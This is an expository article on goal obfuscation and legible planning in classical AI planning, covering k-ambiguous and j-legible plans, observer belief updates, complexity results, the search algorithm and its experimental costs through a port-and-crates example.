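# Goal obfuscation and legible planning: k-ambiguous plans, j-legible plans and observers who know the algorithm

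## An agent, an observer and a set of possible goals

Goal obfuscation and legible planning are two problems in automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a machine can work out a course of action in advance. In both, an agent acts to reach a goal, and an observer sees some trace of its behaviour and tries to infer which goal it has. An agent that obfuscates picks actions that leave several goals consistent with the trace, while an agent that plans legibly picks actions that leave few, ideally one. Obfuscation is useful to a military planner or a shipper of sensitive cargo, while legibility is useful for a robot whose human teammates need to know what it is trying to do without having to ask.

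*A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) treats goal obfuscation and legible planning as one problem. The agent looks for either a k-ambiguous plan, which leaves at least k goals possible from the observer's point of view, or a j-legible plan, which leaves at most j. Both definitions use the same model of what the observer sees and what it can conclude from that.

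### Where the problem came from

Researchers studied the observer's half of the problem first. Work on plan recognition has long asked how to infer what an agent is doing from some of its actions. The traditional method matches the observed actions against a library of known plans. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (Rosa, Honorio and colleagues, 2026) cites Kautz and Allen (1986) for this method. Ramírez and Geffner (2009, 2010) replaced the library with a planner. In their approach, a goal becomes more likely when the observed actions fit an optimal or nearly optimal plan for it.

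Later researchers set out to make recognition easier. In goal recognition design, which Keren, Gal and Karpas introduced in 2014, a designer alters the environment so that behaviour reveals the goal sooner. In work on legible robot motion, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa adjusted the path of a robot's arm so that a person could tell what it was reaching for. Kulkarni and colleagues extended legibility from continuous robot motion to sequences of discrete actions. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018), a survey that tries to organise the field's vocabulary, traces one line of work on hiding goals to goal recognition design and another to research on plans that match what a human expects.

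### Classical planning

Classical planning simplifies the world to a set of fluents, which are facts that may be true or false. A state specifies which fluents are true. An action has preconditions (fluents that must hold before the agent can take it), positive effects (fluents it makes true), negative effects (fluents it makes false) and a cost. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to exactly one next state, written Γ(*s*, *a*), and only the agent's actions change the state. A goal fixes the values of some fluents and leaves the rest open, so many states can satisfy it. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state satisfying the goal, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions.

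Kulkarni and colleagues illustrate their framework with a port, and a simplified version is enough for most purposes. One red crate is on the dock, beside an empty ship with room for a single crate. The agent runs the port. It can take delivery of one new crate, which may be red, blue or green, and it can load a crate onto the ship. The preconditions for loading are that the crate is on the dock and the ship is empty. The effects are that the crate is aboard and no longer on the dock. Each action has a cost of 1. The agent's true goal is to have a red crate aboard and to have received a delivery.

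The agent can achieve this by loading the red crate and then acquiring the new one, or by doing the two in reverse order. Suppose the new crate is blue. Both plans have the minimum cost of 2, and both end in the same state, with the red crate on the ship and the blue one on the dock. An agent that cared only about its task would have no reason to prefer either plan.

### What the observer has to go on

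Goal recognition is the reverse of planning, in that a recogniser starts from an agent's actions and looks for its goal. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) defines a recognition problem by a planning domain, an initial state, a finite set of candidate goals, and an ordered sequence of observed actions, some of which may be missing. The recogniser has to rank the candidate goals.

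How well an observer can identify the goal depends heavily on how much of the plan it sees. Gusmão and colleagues tested a landmark-based recogniser, a program that works out which actions each goal makes unavoidable and counts how many of them have occurred. Across four standard domains, the true goal was among its top-ranked candidates in 45% of problems when a tenth of the plan's actions were visible, and in 99% when all of them were. On the same problems, the language model GPT-5.4 went from 47% to 79%, though with a tenth of the actions visible it named between four and five goals at a time on average. These results suggest that an agent can hide little from a good recogniser once it has completed a plan with every action visible.

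The observer in the framework of Kulkarni and colleagues has a different handicap. It misses no step, but it sees each step coarsely. Their *controlled observability planning problem* has four parts:

- a planning domain D, made up of the fluents, the actions and the initial state;
- a set of *n* candidate goals, one of which is the agent's true goal;
- a set Ω of observation symbols, or tokens;
- an observation function O, which turns each pair of an action and the state it leads to into one token.

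The observation function is many-to-one, so several pairs may produce the same token, and the observer cannot tell them apart. Kulkarni and colleagues call such sensors noisy, although a given pair always produces the same token. In the port there are only two tokens, "load" and "acquire", so the observer learns that a crate went aboard but not which one, and that a delivery came but not its colour. The experiments by Kulkarni and colleagues also use sensors of this kind. In Blocksworld, a test domain in which the agent moves blocks between towers, the observer sees "stack" without learning which block went where.

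The observer knows the domain, including the initial state, so in the port it knows that the dock started with one red crate. It also knows the candidate goals, which are "a crate of colour X aboard and a delivery received" for red, blue and green, and it knows the observation function. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a later book from the same research group, spells out this last assumption. It means that the observer can work back from a token to the actions and states that might have produced it. The observer doesn't know the true goal and can't see the actions directly. The agent sees all of its own actions and can compute in advance what the observer will conclude.

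This setup assumes that the observer knows a lot. That is mostly a cautious assumption when the agent wants to hide its goal, because an adversary who knows less about the port will usually work out less. It is optimistic when the agent wants to show its goal, since a teammate who has forgotten what stood on the dock this morning will learn nothing from the order in which the agent loads it. For this reason, Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, don't assume that the agent and observer share a model. Their agent has to be legible under its own estimate of the observer's model of it, and that estimate may be wrong.

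The observer is also passive, so it cannot walk round the dock for a better view or interfere. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) describes this as a common and usually unstated limitation of earlier work on goal recognition. Kulkarni and colleagues list an active observer as a topic for future research.

### How the observer's belief changes

The observer's belief is the set of states the world might be in, given every token so far. The initial belief *b*₀ contains every state that would have produced the first sensor reading. In the port, the observer knows the inventory, so *b*₀ contains a single state.

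Each new token then sets off the same routine. The observer takes every state in its current belief and, for each one, every action whose preconditions hold there. It works out where the action would lead and what token it would produce. If that token matches the one that arrived, the resulting state goes into the new belief; otherwise the observer discards it. In symbols, with *o*ᵢ₊₁ for the new token:

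*b*ᵢ₊₁ = { *s*′ : *s*′ = Γ(*s*, *a*) for some *s* in *b*ᵢ and some action *a* possible in *s*, with O(*a*, *s*′) = *o*ᵢ₊₁ }

The port's two plans send the observer through quite different beliefs.

| | Load, then acquire | Acquire, then load |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Red crate on the dock, ship empty (1 state) | Red crate on the dock, ship empty (1 state) |
| After the first token | Red crate aboard, dock empty (1 state) | Old red crate on the dock beside a new one, which is red, blue or green (3 states) |
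| After the second token | Old red crate aboard, new crate of any of the three colours on the dock (3 states) | New crate of any of the three colours, with either the old or the new crate aboard (6 states) |
| Colours that may be aboard | Red | Red, blue, green |

The two plans contain the same actions in a different order. When "load" comes first, the agent could have loaded only one crate. The delivery that follows expands the observer's belief from one state to three, but all three have a red crate on the ship. Uncertainty about the state therefore need not bring uncertainty about the goal. When "acquire" comes first, the observer no longer knows what is on the dock, and the "load" that follows could have put any colour aboard. Each of the three goals then holds in at least one state of the final belief.

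A belief is the set of states the world may be in, but for some purposes the observer also needs to know how the world may have reached them. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore define the *belief plan set* as all the sequences of states and actions that take one state from each successive belief, such that every action was possible when taken and leads to the next state. After "acquire" the belief includes a state with a new blue crate on the dock, and after "load" it includes one with a green crate aboard, but no action leads from the first to the second, so the last condition excludes any plan containing both. Load-then-acquire induces a belief plan set of three plans, one for each colour the delivery might have had. Acquire-then-load induces six, of which four put a red crate aboard (the old one in three cases, a newly delivered one in the fourth), one puts a blue crate aboard and one a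 green.

The observer in this framework keeps a goal on its list as long as one state in the belief satisfies it, however odd the plan that leads there, so it does not treat the counts above as odds of four to one to one in favour of red. Chakraborti and colleagues contrast this observer, who accepts any consistent plan, with one who expects the agent to act efficiently and judges the goals accordingly.

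In the port example, the two observers would agree. All six plans cost 2 and no candidate goal has a plan of lower cost, so expecting efficiency doesn't help an observer rule out a colour. But this depends on every goal including the delivery. If the goals were just "a crate of colour X aboard", red would need one action and the other colours two. On seeing "acquire" followed by "load", an observer who expected efficiency would rule out red, since an agent that wanted red aboard would have skipped the delivery. The observer who accepts any consistent plan would still consider all three colours possible, so whether a plan is ambiguous depends on what the observer assumes about the agent.

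### Judging the finished trace or every step

Kulkarni and colleagues assume an *offline* observer, who receives the tokens only after the agent has finished and judges the trace as a whole. An *online* observer receives each token as the agent acts and forms a view after every step, based on the tokens so far.

An online observer at the port who sees "load" first knows the goal halfway through the plan. The ship's only place is taken, the crate in it must be red, and no other goal can still be reached. If the observer sees "acquire" first, it learns nothing about the goal from that token or the second one.

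The offline view ignores when the observer learns the goal. Suppose the port has a third action, hoisting a flag in the colour of the cargo, and the observer can see the flag's colour. Acquire, load and hoist then ends with only red possible, so an offline observer would call it as informative as load-then-acquire. A dock worker who had to prepare for the cargo would disagree, because they wouldn't know which cargo to expect until the third step. This points to some tension in the framework itself. Kulkarni and colleagues write that in cooperative settings an agent must communicate its intentions "as quickly and clearly as possible", yet an observer who sees nothing until the end can assess only the clarity. The work on legible robot motion from which they took the idea assumed an online observer from the start.

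Chakraborti and colleagues think legibility is more useful online, because the final state often makes the goal plain once the plan is over. They say much the same about hiding, because an agent that wants to evade pursuit or surveillance has less to gain after the plan ends. They still see many offline problems wherever the sensors are coarse or incomplete. The port is one of these, because an observer who studies the whole trace after acquire-then-load still will not learn what is on the ship.

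Timing can also be part of the measure itself. Persiani and Hellström score how well a plan singles out its true goal, apply the same score to each prefix (the plan's first *n* steps), and take a weighted average over all the prefixes. With all the weight on the complete plan, the average is the offline score. A designer who wants the goal to be clear early can put more weight on the shorter prefixes.

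## k-ambiguous and j-legible plans: definitions and how far they mirror each other

Kulkarni and colleagues judge a plan by how many candidate goals it leaves in the observer's final belief. A goal counts if at least one state in that belief satisfies it. Write π for the plan, *B*(π) for the final belief it induces and 𝒢 for the set of *n* candidate goals. The count is then

*N*(π) = |{ *G* in 𝒢 : some state *s* in *B*(π) satisfies *G* }|

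and the two definitions are:

- π is a *k-ambiguous plan* if it reaches the true goal and *N*(π) ≥ *k*;
- π is a *j-legible plan* if it reaches the true goal and *N*(π) ≤ *j*.

Both *k* and *j* are whole numbers from 1 to *n*.

In the port example, load-then-acquire leaves only red possible, so *N* = 1 and the plan is 1-legible. Acquire-then-load leaves all three colours possible, so *N* = 3 and the plan is 3-ambiguous, the most that three candidate goals allow. It is also 2-ambiguous and 1-ambiguous. It is 3-legible too, but so is every plan when there are only three goals.

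Only an agent that wants red aboard has this choice. A blue crate has to arrive before anyone can load it, so an agent that wants blue must acquire one first, and the tokens "acquire, load" leave all three colours possible. That agent has a 3-ambiguous plan but no 1-legible or 2-legible one. Persiani and Hellström note more generally that a task's constraints may rule out any sufficiently legible plan.

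An agent can also change what the observer can see. In an earlier version of their paper, Kulkarni and colleagues had a physical robot put sugar in a cup while a person watched. The candidate goals were sugar in the cup and salt in the cup. In the 2-ambiguous plan, the robot distracts the person by asking them to stir something, then picks up an unlabelled container that holds sugar. The person learns only that the robot picked up an ingredient and poured it. In the 1-legible plan, the robot gets the person's attention by asking them to pass the sugar, then picks up the labelled container and pours from it. Each plan has three actions. The model represents the person's attention as an ordinary fluent, and the observation function gives less specific tokens when the person is not attending.

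### One count with two thresholds

The earlier version describes legibility as "exactly opposite" to obfuscation, which is right for a single finished plan. A plan that reaches the true goal is (*k* − 1)-legible exactly when it is not *k*-ambiguous. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* defines a legibility score inversely proportional to *N*, so it ranks plans in the same order.

Better sensors may also make an ambiguous plan stop being ambiguous, but a legible plan stays legible. Suppose the port's sensors improve, so that some events that used to share a token now produce different ones. For a given plan, the observer can then rule out everything it could before, and perhaps more, so *N* can't rise.

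*Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019) combines both thresholds in one problem, applying "at least *k*" to one observer and "at most *j*" to another. With only one observer, a plan could meet both thresholds only when *k* ≤ *j*, because the same number would have to satisfy both. Two observers with different sensors have different beliefs, so *k* can be larger than *j*.

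The opposition holds for individual plans, but an agent may have both a 3-ambiguous plan and a 2-legible one, as it does in the port when the true goal is red. If it has no 3-ambiguous plan, every plan it has is 2-legible. Finding an ambiguous plan and finding a legible one are therefore separate problems, and one may be harder than the other.

### Goal diversity

The count treats all goals as equally different. Suppose red and blue crates hold two makes of ammunition, green crates hold grain, and an inspector wants to know whether the ship is carrying ammunition. A plan that leaves only red and blue possible is 2-ambiguous, but the inspector can still infer from it that the ship is carrying ammunition.

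Kulkarni and colleagues allow for this by defining the two kinds of plan more generally, using a *goal diversity measure*, which is any measure of how varied the goals in the final belief are. A *k*-ambiguous plan is then "at least *k* goal-diverse", and a *j*-legible plan is "at most *j* goal-diverse". The only measure they give is the simplest one, the plain count *N*. For the inspector, a better measure would count kinds of cargo rather than colours, so that red and blue together scored 1.

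The same change would help a friendly observer. If a dock worker only has to know whether to fetch the ammunition handlers, a plan that leaves red and blue possible is clear enough, even though *N* = 2. In both cases the right measure depends on how the observer will use what they learn about the goal. The framework doesn't model this, so whoever sets up the problem has to supply it.

### Some runs and all runs

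The definitions look like mirror images because one has "at least" where the other has "at most". They look less alike once we ask what it takes to show that a plan meets them. Call a sequence of states and actions that the domain allows a *run*. The final belief contains exactly the states in which some run with the observed tokens could have ended. So the definitions amount to the following:

- A plan that reaches the true goal is *k*-ambiguous if there are *k* − 1 other goals, each of which some run with the same tokens would have achieved.
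- A plan that reaches the true goal is *j*-legible if there are *n* − *j* goals that no run with the same tokens would have achieved.

Ambiguity is an existential property and legibility a universal one, so we can prove ambiguity with a few suitable runs but must consider every run that fits the tokens to prove legibility. To show that acquire-then-load is 3-ambiguous, we need only two other runs, one that acquires and loads a blue crate and one that does the same with a green crate. To show that load-then-acquire is 1-legible, we have to go through its entire belief plan set, which has only three members in the port but can be enormous in a larger domain.

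(A single run may achieve several goals at once. In one Blocksworld example from the earlier version, the agent's plan ends with block A on B and B on C, and "A on B" and "B on C" are both candidate goals. Both are in the belief because both are true.)

The difference between some runs and all runs explains why assuming a well-informed observer is cautious for hiding a goal and optimistic for showing one. An observer who knows less than the agent supposes has to allow for extra runs, which can only add goals to the belief. An ambiguous plan therefore stays ambiguous, but a legible plan may no longer be legible. If the observer knows more than the agent supposes, legible plans stay legible, but an ambiguous plan may have depended on runs that the observer can rule out.

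### How hard it is to find each kind of plan

Kulkarni and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete. They state the theorem for the controlled observability problem as a whole, without distinguishing ambiguous from legible plans. EXPSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most exponentially with the length of the problem's description. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. Ordinary classical planning is PSPACE-complete, a result that Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, credits to Bylander (1994). PSPACE allows memory to grow only polynomially and is known to be strictly smaller than EXPSPACE.

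Exponential memory is enough to find either a k-ambiguous or a j-legible plan. With |F| fluents there are 2^|F| possible states. A belief is a set of states, so there are 2^(2^|F|) possible beliefs, but storing one takes at most one bit per state, or 2^|F| bits. A computer can guess the plan one action at a time and keep only the current state and belief in memory.

To show that the problem can be this hard, Kulkarni and colleagues start from planning without observations, where the agent does not know which of several states it starts in and learns nothing as it acts. It needs one fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every possible starting state. Haslum and Jonsson (1999) proved in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information* that deciding whether such a sequence exists is EXPSPACE-complete.

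The reduction turns any problem of this kind into a problem about an observer. If the original goal is φ, the new problem has two candidate goals, φ and not-φ, and every state satisfies exactly one of them. The agent then looks for a plan that achieves φ and leaves exactly one goal in the final belief. If it finds one, no state in the belief satisfies not-φ, so the plan achieves φ from every possible starting state, as the original problem required.

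Kulkarni and colleagues describe this as the case where *k* = *j* = 1. "Exactly one goal" means at least one and at most one, but every plan that reaches the goal already meets the "at least one" condition. The agent's own final state is always in the belief and always satisfies the true goal, so every such plan is 1-ambiguous. All the difficulty in the reduction therefore comes from "at most one". The proof applies to legible plans and gives no reason to think that ambiguous plans are equally hard to find.

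Even for legible plans, the proof needs some repair, because as printed it gives the observer no tokens. Without tokens, the observer could not tell which sequence of actions the agent chose, so its belief would include every state that any sequence might have led to. The reduction works if each token names the action and reveals nothing else about the state.

Haslum and Jonsson's proof also uses actions whose effects depend on the state in which the agent takes them, while the actions in the framework of Kulkarni and colleagues have fixed effects. This difference matters because Haslum and Jonsson show that planning without observations is only PSPACE-complete when the effects are deterministic and fixed. But the many-to-one observation function seems to solve this problem, because we can replace each state-dependent action with several fixed ones, one for each case and outcome, and give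 them all the same token. The observer then still has to consider every case, so finding legible plans still appears to be EXPSPACE-hard.

Ambiguous plans are easier in the worst case. What follows is an original argument, not one that Kulkarni and colleagues give. To decide whether a *k*-ambiguous plan exists, a computer can proceed like this:

1. Guess *k* candidate goals, including the true one. Assign a starting state to each. The true goal gets the agent's actual starting state, and the others get any states in the initial belief.
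2. Guess one action for each of the *k* states. Check that its preconditions hold, and that all *k* actions and resulting states produce the same token. Replace each state with its successor.
3. Repeat step 2 until every state satisfies the goal assigned to it, then answer yes.

If the procedure succeeds, the actions guessed for the first state form a plan that reaches the true goal, and the other *k* − 1 runs show that *k* − 1 other goals are in the final belief. Conversely, any *k*-ambiguous plan supplies *k* runs that make the procedure succeed.

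The computer never needs to store a belief. It stores *k* states, which take *k* × |F| bits, and a step counter of about the same size, so that it can stop once some combination of states must have repeated. Since *k* is at most the number of candidate goals in the problem's description, the memory needed is polynomial. (This assumes that looking up a token, or checking whether a state is in the initial belief, takes at most polynomial memory.) By Savitch's theorem, which Kulkarni and colleagues also use, a computer can avoid the guessing by using the square of that memory, so the problem is in PSPACE. When *k* = 1 the problem is classical planning, which is PSPACE-complete, so finding ambiguous plans is PSPACE-complete as well.

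The smallest Blocksworld problem in the experiments of Kulkarni and colleagues has 29 fluents. With *k* = 3, the procedure has to store three states, or 87 bits, while a table that could record any belief would need one bit for each of about 537 million states. But this problem has only four blocks and a gripper, which can physically be in just 125 states. The actual beliefs are therefore tiny, and the theoretical gap, which concerns how the worst case grows, is unlikely to show up in running times on problems of this size.

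Logicians have found a similar jump in complexity for *hyperproperties*, which are properties that depend on how several runs of a system compare. HyperLTL is a logic for stating them. *Deciding Hyperproperties* (2016) proves that deciding whether a HyperLTL formula can be true at all is PSPACE-complete if the formula only requires that certain runs exist. According to *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025), the complexity rises to EXPSPACE when the formula requires some runs to stand in a certain relation to all runs. Rewriting such a formula without the "all" makes it exponentially longer. The problems differ because the runs that satisfy a HyperLTL formula can be chosen freely, while a planning agent is limited to the runs that its domain allows. But in both cases the extra complexity comes from having to check every run.

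### The true goal stays in the belief

The agent's own run always fits the tokens, so the true goal is always among the goals that *N* counts. A 1-legible plan therefore identifies the true goal. An ambiguous plan can leave the observer undecided among *k* goals, but it can't make the observer sure of a false one. All of this assumes that the observer's model of the domain is correct. An observer who doesn't know about one of the agent's actions may rule out the true goal.

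Unlike this observer, one who assigns probabilities to goals can be led to favour a false goal. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026), a paper on robot motion, distinguishes two ways of hiding a goal. An ambiguous path makes the goals hard to tell apart, while a decoy path makes a false goal look likely. In one test, the agent headed for the decoy before turning towards its true goal. For several steps in the middle of the path, the observer was almost certain that the decoy was the true goal, and it didn't change its mind until nearly step 30. Legibility therefore has two opposites, confusion and error, and the count *N* can represent only confusion.

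The same paper describes a scenario in which the most legible path and the most ambiguous path would both be the straight line to the goal. With *N*, this could happen only if every plan that reached the goal left the same number of goals possible.

### What the observer knows about the agent's method

The observer in this framework knows what the agent can do, but its belief doesn't account for how the agent chooses a plan. Suppose a worker at the port has learned that the agent always picks the most legible plan available. She sees "acquire" followed by "load", and the belief the framework assigns her still includes all three colours. But an agent that wanted red aboard would have loaded first, so she can rule out red, leaving two.

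Accurate knowledge of this kind can only help a friendly observer. The true goal always passes the test, because the agent's method produced this plan for that goal. The test therefore rules out only false goals.

The same reasoning threatens an agent that wants to hide its goal. A run that delivers blue and fits the tokens protects an agent that wants red only if an agent that wanted blue might have chosen that run. In the port example it would have, because it had no alternative. But the definition of a *k*-ambiguous plan doesn't guarantee this, and according to the earlier version of the paper, *k*-ambiguity assumes an observer with no access to the agent's planning algorithm. An observer with access can mount a replay attack, running the algorithm on each candidate goal to see which ones yield the observed tokens.

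### When the ambiguity appears and how plausible it is

*N* doesn't measure when the observer was in doubt or how plausible each goal is. An example in the earlier version of the paper shows how much *N* can leave out.

Four blocks stand in a tower, with B on C, C on A and A on D. The true goal is to have A on B, and the other candidates are B on C and D on C. The observer sees the type of each action but not which block is involved. The shortest plan uses six actions to take the tower apart and put A on B. The plan that Kulkarni and colleagues give as 3-ambiguous starts with the same six actions and then adds six more, in which the agent picks up C and D, puts them down again, and then stacks C on D.

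An observer who knows how the tower stood at the start can follow the first five actions exactly, because only one action fits each token. After the sixth, A may be on B, C or D. The only candidate goal satisfied in any of these states is A on B, so *N* = 1 when the agent achieves its goal. The shortest plan stops there and is therefore 1-legible, although it wasn't chosen for legibility. All the ambiguity comes from the actions the agent takes afterwards. Two would have been enough, since picking up C and stacking it on D already brings *N* to 3.

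The three goals also differ greatly in plausibility. B was on C at the start, so an agent with that goal had no reason to move anything. Putting D on C takes at least eight actions, and the agent took twelve. An observer who expected an efficient agent would have ruled out B on C at the first "unstack", yet that goal still counts fully as one of the plan's three goals.

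## How the plans are computed and what they cost

An ordinary planner can search through states alone. To find k-ambiguous and j-legible plans, Kulkarni and colleagues search through combinations of a state and the observer's belief, because whether a state is a good place to stop depends on what the observer saw on the way there. Their Algorithm 1 finds both kinds of plan, and only the goal test and the heuristic differ between them.

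### The search

A node in the search holds the agent's true state, the observer's full belief, and a small sample of that belief. The sample contains the true state and up to Δ − 1 other states, where Δ is a counter that starts at 1. The planner uses the sample to decide whether it has been at a node before. It works as follows:

1. Take the node with the lowest heuristic value from the open list, which holds the nodes still waiting.
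2. Apply the goal test. If the node passes, return the plan that led to it.
3. If it fails, put its sample on the closed list. For every action possible in the true state, work out the next state, the token the observer would receive and the belief that would result.
4. Give each new node a sample and a heuristic value, and add it to the open list unless its sample is already on the closed list.

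This inner loop is a greedy best-first search. It expands the node that looks closest to success and ignores the length of the path to it, so the plan it returns may be longer than necessary. Each time the open list empties, an outer loop raises Δ by 1 and the search continues, until Δ equals the number of states in the domain.

### Goal tests and heuristics

For a *k*-ambiguous plan, the planner picks *k* − 1 decoy goals at random to go with the true one. A node passes the test if the true state satisfies the true goal and each decoy holds somewhere in the full belief. The search here always pursues the true goal, whereas the published algorithm picks the goal to pursue at random from the *k*, as a defence against replay attacks. If no plan works for one choice of decoys, the planner tries another, and as a last resort it lowers *k*. With five candidate goals and *k* = 3, there are six pairs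 of decoys to try.

For a j-legible plan, the goal test is the definition itself, applied to the true state and the full belief.

The heuristics, with *s* for the true state and *b* for the belief, are:

- k-ambiguous: *h* = *h*_true(*s*) + *h*_keep(*b*)
- j-legible: *h* = *h*_true(*s*) + *h*_keep(*b*) − *h*_exclude(*b*)

The term *h*_true(*s*) estimates how far the agent is from its goal. The term *h*_keep(*b*) estimates how far the belief is from containing the other goals that are to remain possible. For a k-ambiguous plan, it is the largest of the distances to the *k* − 1 decoy goals, since the plan isn't finished until the last decoy is in the belief. In the earlier version of their paper, Kulkarni and colleagues measured each distance from the state in the belief closest to that goal. The term *h*_exclude(*b*) estimates how far the belief is from containing the *n* − *j* goals that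 the observer should be able to rule out, and it has a minus sign because the planner should move the belief away from them.

The legibility heuristic oddly includes *h*_keep, even though a j-legible plan doesn't have to leave as many as *j* goals possible. With *j* = 2, the term favours nodes that come close to leaving a second goal possible, so the heuristic may lead the search away from a clearer plan that the goal test would accept.

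### Two searches at the port

The port example is small enough to work through by hand. The true goal is again to have a red crate aboard and a delivery received. Suppose the heuristic gives the exact number of actions remaining. The blue and green goals are equally far from every belief in the table, so one distance is enough for both.

| Node | Seeking a 3-ambiguous plan | Seeking a 1-legible plan |
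|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Load red | 1 + ∞ | 1 − ∞ |
| Acquire a crate of any colour | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Acquire blue, load red | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Load red, acquire blue | 0 + ∞ | 0 − ∞ |

A planner looking for a 3-ambiguous plan avoids loading first, since that would rule out blue and green. The three possible deliveries each have a value of 2. If the planner picks blue, loading the blue crate next would make the true goal unreachable, but loading the red crate reduces the value to 0. The belief then contains a state for each colour, so the node passes the test.

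A planner looking for a 1-legible plan chooses "load red" first because its value is minus infinity (a real program would need a large but finite negative number). Any delivery then completes the plan, and red is the only colour that can be aboard. Both searches succeed after expanding two nodes.

With exact distances, 0 in the ambiguity column means that the planner has finished, but 0 in the legibility column appears at the start, halfway through and at the end of a plan that fails the test. The subtracted term also rewards some distance that legibility doesn't require. A goal one action away from every state in the final belief is just as absent from that belief as a goal twenty actions away, but the heuristic still favors moving farther from it.

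### Why Δ has to grow

At Δ = 1, the sample contains only the true state, so the planner treats any two nodes with the same true state as duplicates. This loses nothing in ordinary planning, because the state determines everything the agent can do next. Here, though, two paths may lead to the same state but leave the observer with different beliefs.

Suppose the port expects no red crates today, so the delivery must be blue or green, and suppose the heuristic measures only the distance to the true goal. The planner is searching for a 3-ambiguous plan. Loading and acquiring now tie, and the planner happens to try loading first. It reaches the state with red aboard and blue on the dock, which fails the test because the observer knows that red is aboard, so the planner closes that state. It closes the state with red aboard and green on the dock for the same reason. Later it tries acquiring the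 blue crate and then loading the red one. This path would pass the test, but it ends in a state that is already closed, so the planner discards it and the search at Δ = 1 ends without a plan.

At Δ = 2, the sample includes one more state from the belief. On the path that acquires first, this state can be "blue aboard, red on the dock", which is never in the belief when loading comes first. The samples then differ, so the planner keeps the node and finds the plan.

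Once the sample is large enough to hold the whole belief, two nodes are duplicates only if they have the same state and the same belief. The planner can then safely discard one of them, because the state and belief together determine everything that can follow. No belief has more states than the domain does, so the search is complete by the time the outer loop ends.

This guarantee requires the planner to try every sample of the current size that contains the true state, as *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* states explicitly. It also requires a step that the printed pseudocode of Algorithm 1 leaves out. The pseudocode has a list of nodes to carry over to the next value of Δ, but the planner adds nothing to it at Δ = 1, so the later rounds would have nothing to search. In the version for two observers, the planner makes samples of size Δ + 1 when those of size Δ run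 out and saves them for the next round. The earlier version of Algorithm 1 starts again from the initial state for each value of Δ.

How far Δ has to rise depends on the kind of plan. For a k-ambiguous plan, it never has to exceed *k*, although Kulkarni and colleagues don't say so. A sample of *k* states is enough to track, at the same time, all the runs needed to prove ambiguity, and extra states in the belief don't make the plan less ambiguous.

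Extra states in the belief can make the planner miss a legible plan. In the port without red deliveries, suppose the planner is searching for a 1-legible plan and tries acquiring first. That path leaves four states in the belief, including the only two that loading first would leave. At Δ = 2, the planner closes a sample consisting of exactly those two. When it then tries loading first, it treats the new node as a duplicate and discards the legible plan. It needs Δ = 3 to distinguish the two paths. In a larger domain, Δ may have to be as high as the number of states in the largest belief.

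Raising Δ quickly increases the computation needed. The smallest Blocksworld problem has 125 states, so there are at most 125 different samples at Δ = 1. At Δ = 2, each true state can be combined with any of the 124 others, which gives up to 15,500 samples, and at Δ = 3 there are up to 953,250.

### What the experiments found

Kulkarni and colleagues tested the algorithm on 50 random problems in each of three standard domains. The Blocksworld problems had four to eight blocks. Logistics involves moving packages by truck and aeroplane, and Driverlog adds drivers who have to walk to their trucks. The observer saw only the name of each action, such as "load truck". Every problem had five candidate goals, and each run had a 20-minute limit.

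The planner was a modified version of Pyperplan, a small planner written in Python. It estimated distances with a heuristic that ignores the negative effects of actions. The table shows averages, and its last row shows the problems that Kulkarni and colleagues left out because a search ran out of time.

| | Blocksworld | Logistics | Driverlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a 3-ambiguous plan | 197 s | 206 s | 145 s |
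| Time for a 2-legible plan | 214 s | 248 s | 186 s |
| Time for an optimal plan | 1.0 s | 8.3 s | 1.5 s |
| Length of the 3-ambiguous plan | 12.3 | 28.6 | 14.3 |
| Length of the 2-legible plan | 12.4 | 27.3 | 13.5 |
| Length of the optimal plan | 9.6 | 23.7 | 11.2 |
| Problems left out | 8 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

The 3-ambiguous plans were 21 to 28% longer than optimal plans, and the 2-legible plans were 15 to 29% longer. These figures probably overstate the extra length that ambiguity and legibility require, because a greedy search tends to return longer plans than necessary even for an ordinary goal. A comparison with ordinary plans from the same greedy search would have shown how much of the extra length came from the search itself.

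Computing time rose much more, by a factor of about 25 in Logistics and 200 in Blocksworld for the ambiguous plans. Much of the increase comes from tracking the observer's belief, the set of states the observer considers possible. For each new node, the planner has to try every action in each of those states, then estimate distances from the belief to several goals. With the 144 actions of the largest Blocksworld problem, a belief of 1,000 states means checking 144,000 combinations for one token. For the ambiguous plans, the planner also maintains a belief plan set at every node to defend against replay attacks. The legible plans don't include this defence, but they still took longer to compute in all three domains.

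The average times look better than they should because the table covers only the 125 problems on which both searches succeeded. The other 25 were dropped because at least one search reached the 20-minute limit. If the ambiguity search had timed out on all 25, and each of those runs counted as exactly 20 minutes, its averages would be 357 seconds in Blocksworld, 425 in Logistics and 272 in Driverlog. The true averages could be lower, since some of the dropped problems may have failed only on legibility, or higher, since a run stopped at 20 minutes might have needed hours. The average plan lengths are probably too low as well, if the harder problems also need longer plans.

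The tests of legibility were also rather weak. Each problem had five candidate goals, but the legibility search used only three and allowed two to remain, so the observer had to be able to rule out just one. The ambiguity search also used three goals and required all three to remain. With three goals, every plan that reaches the true one is either 3-ambiguous or 2-legible. This includes the optimal plan, which took a few seconds to find, and a single pass through the belief updates would have shown which property it had. Kulkarni and colleagues don't report how often it had each property, so it is hard to say how much of the extra time and length was necessary.

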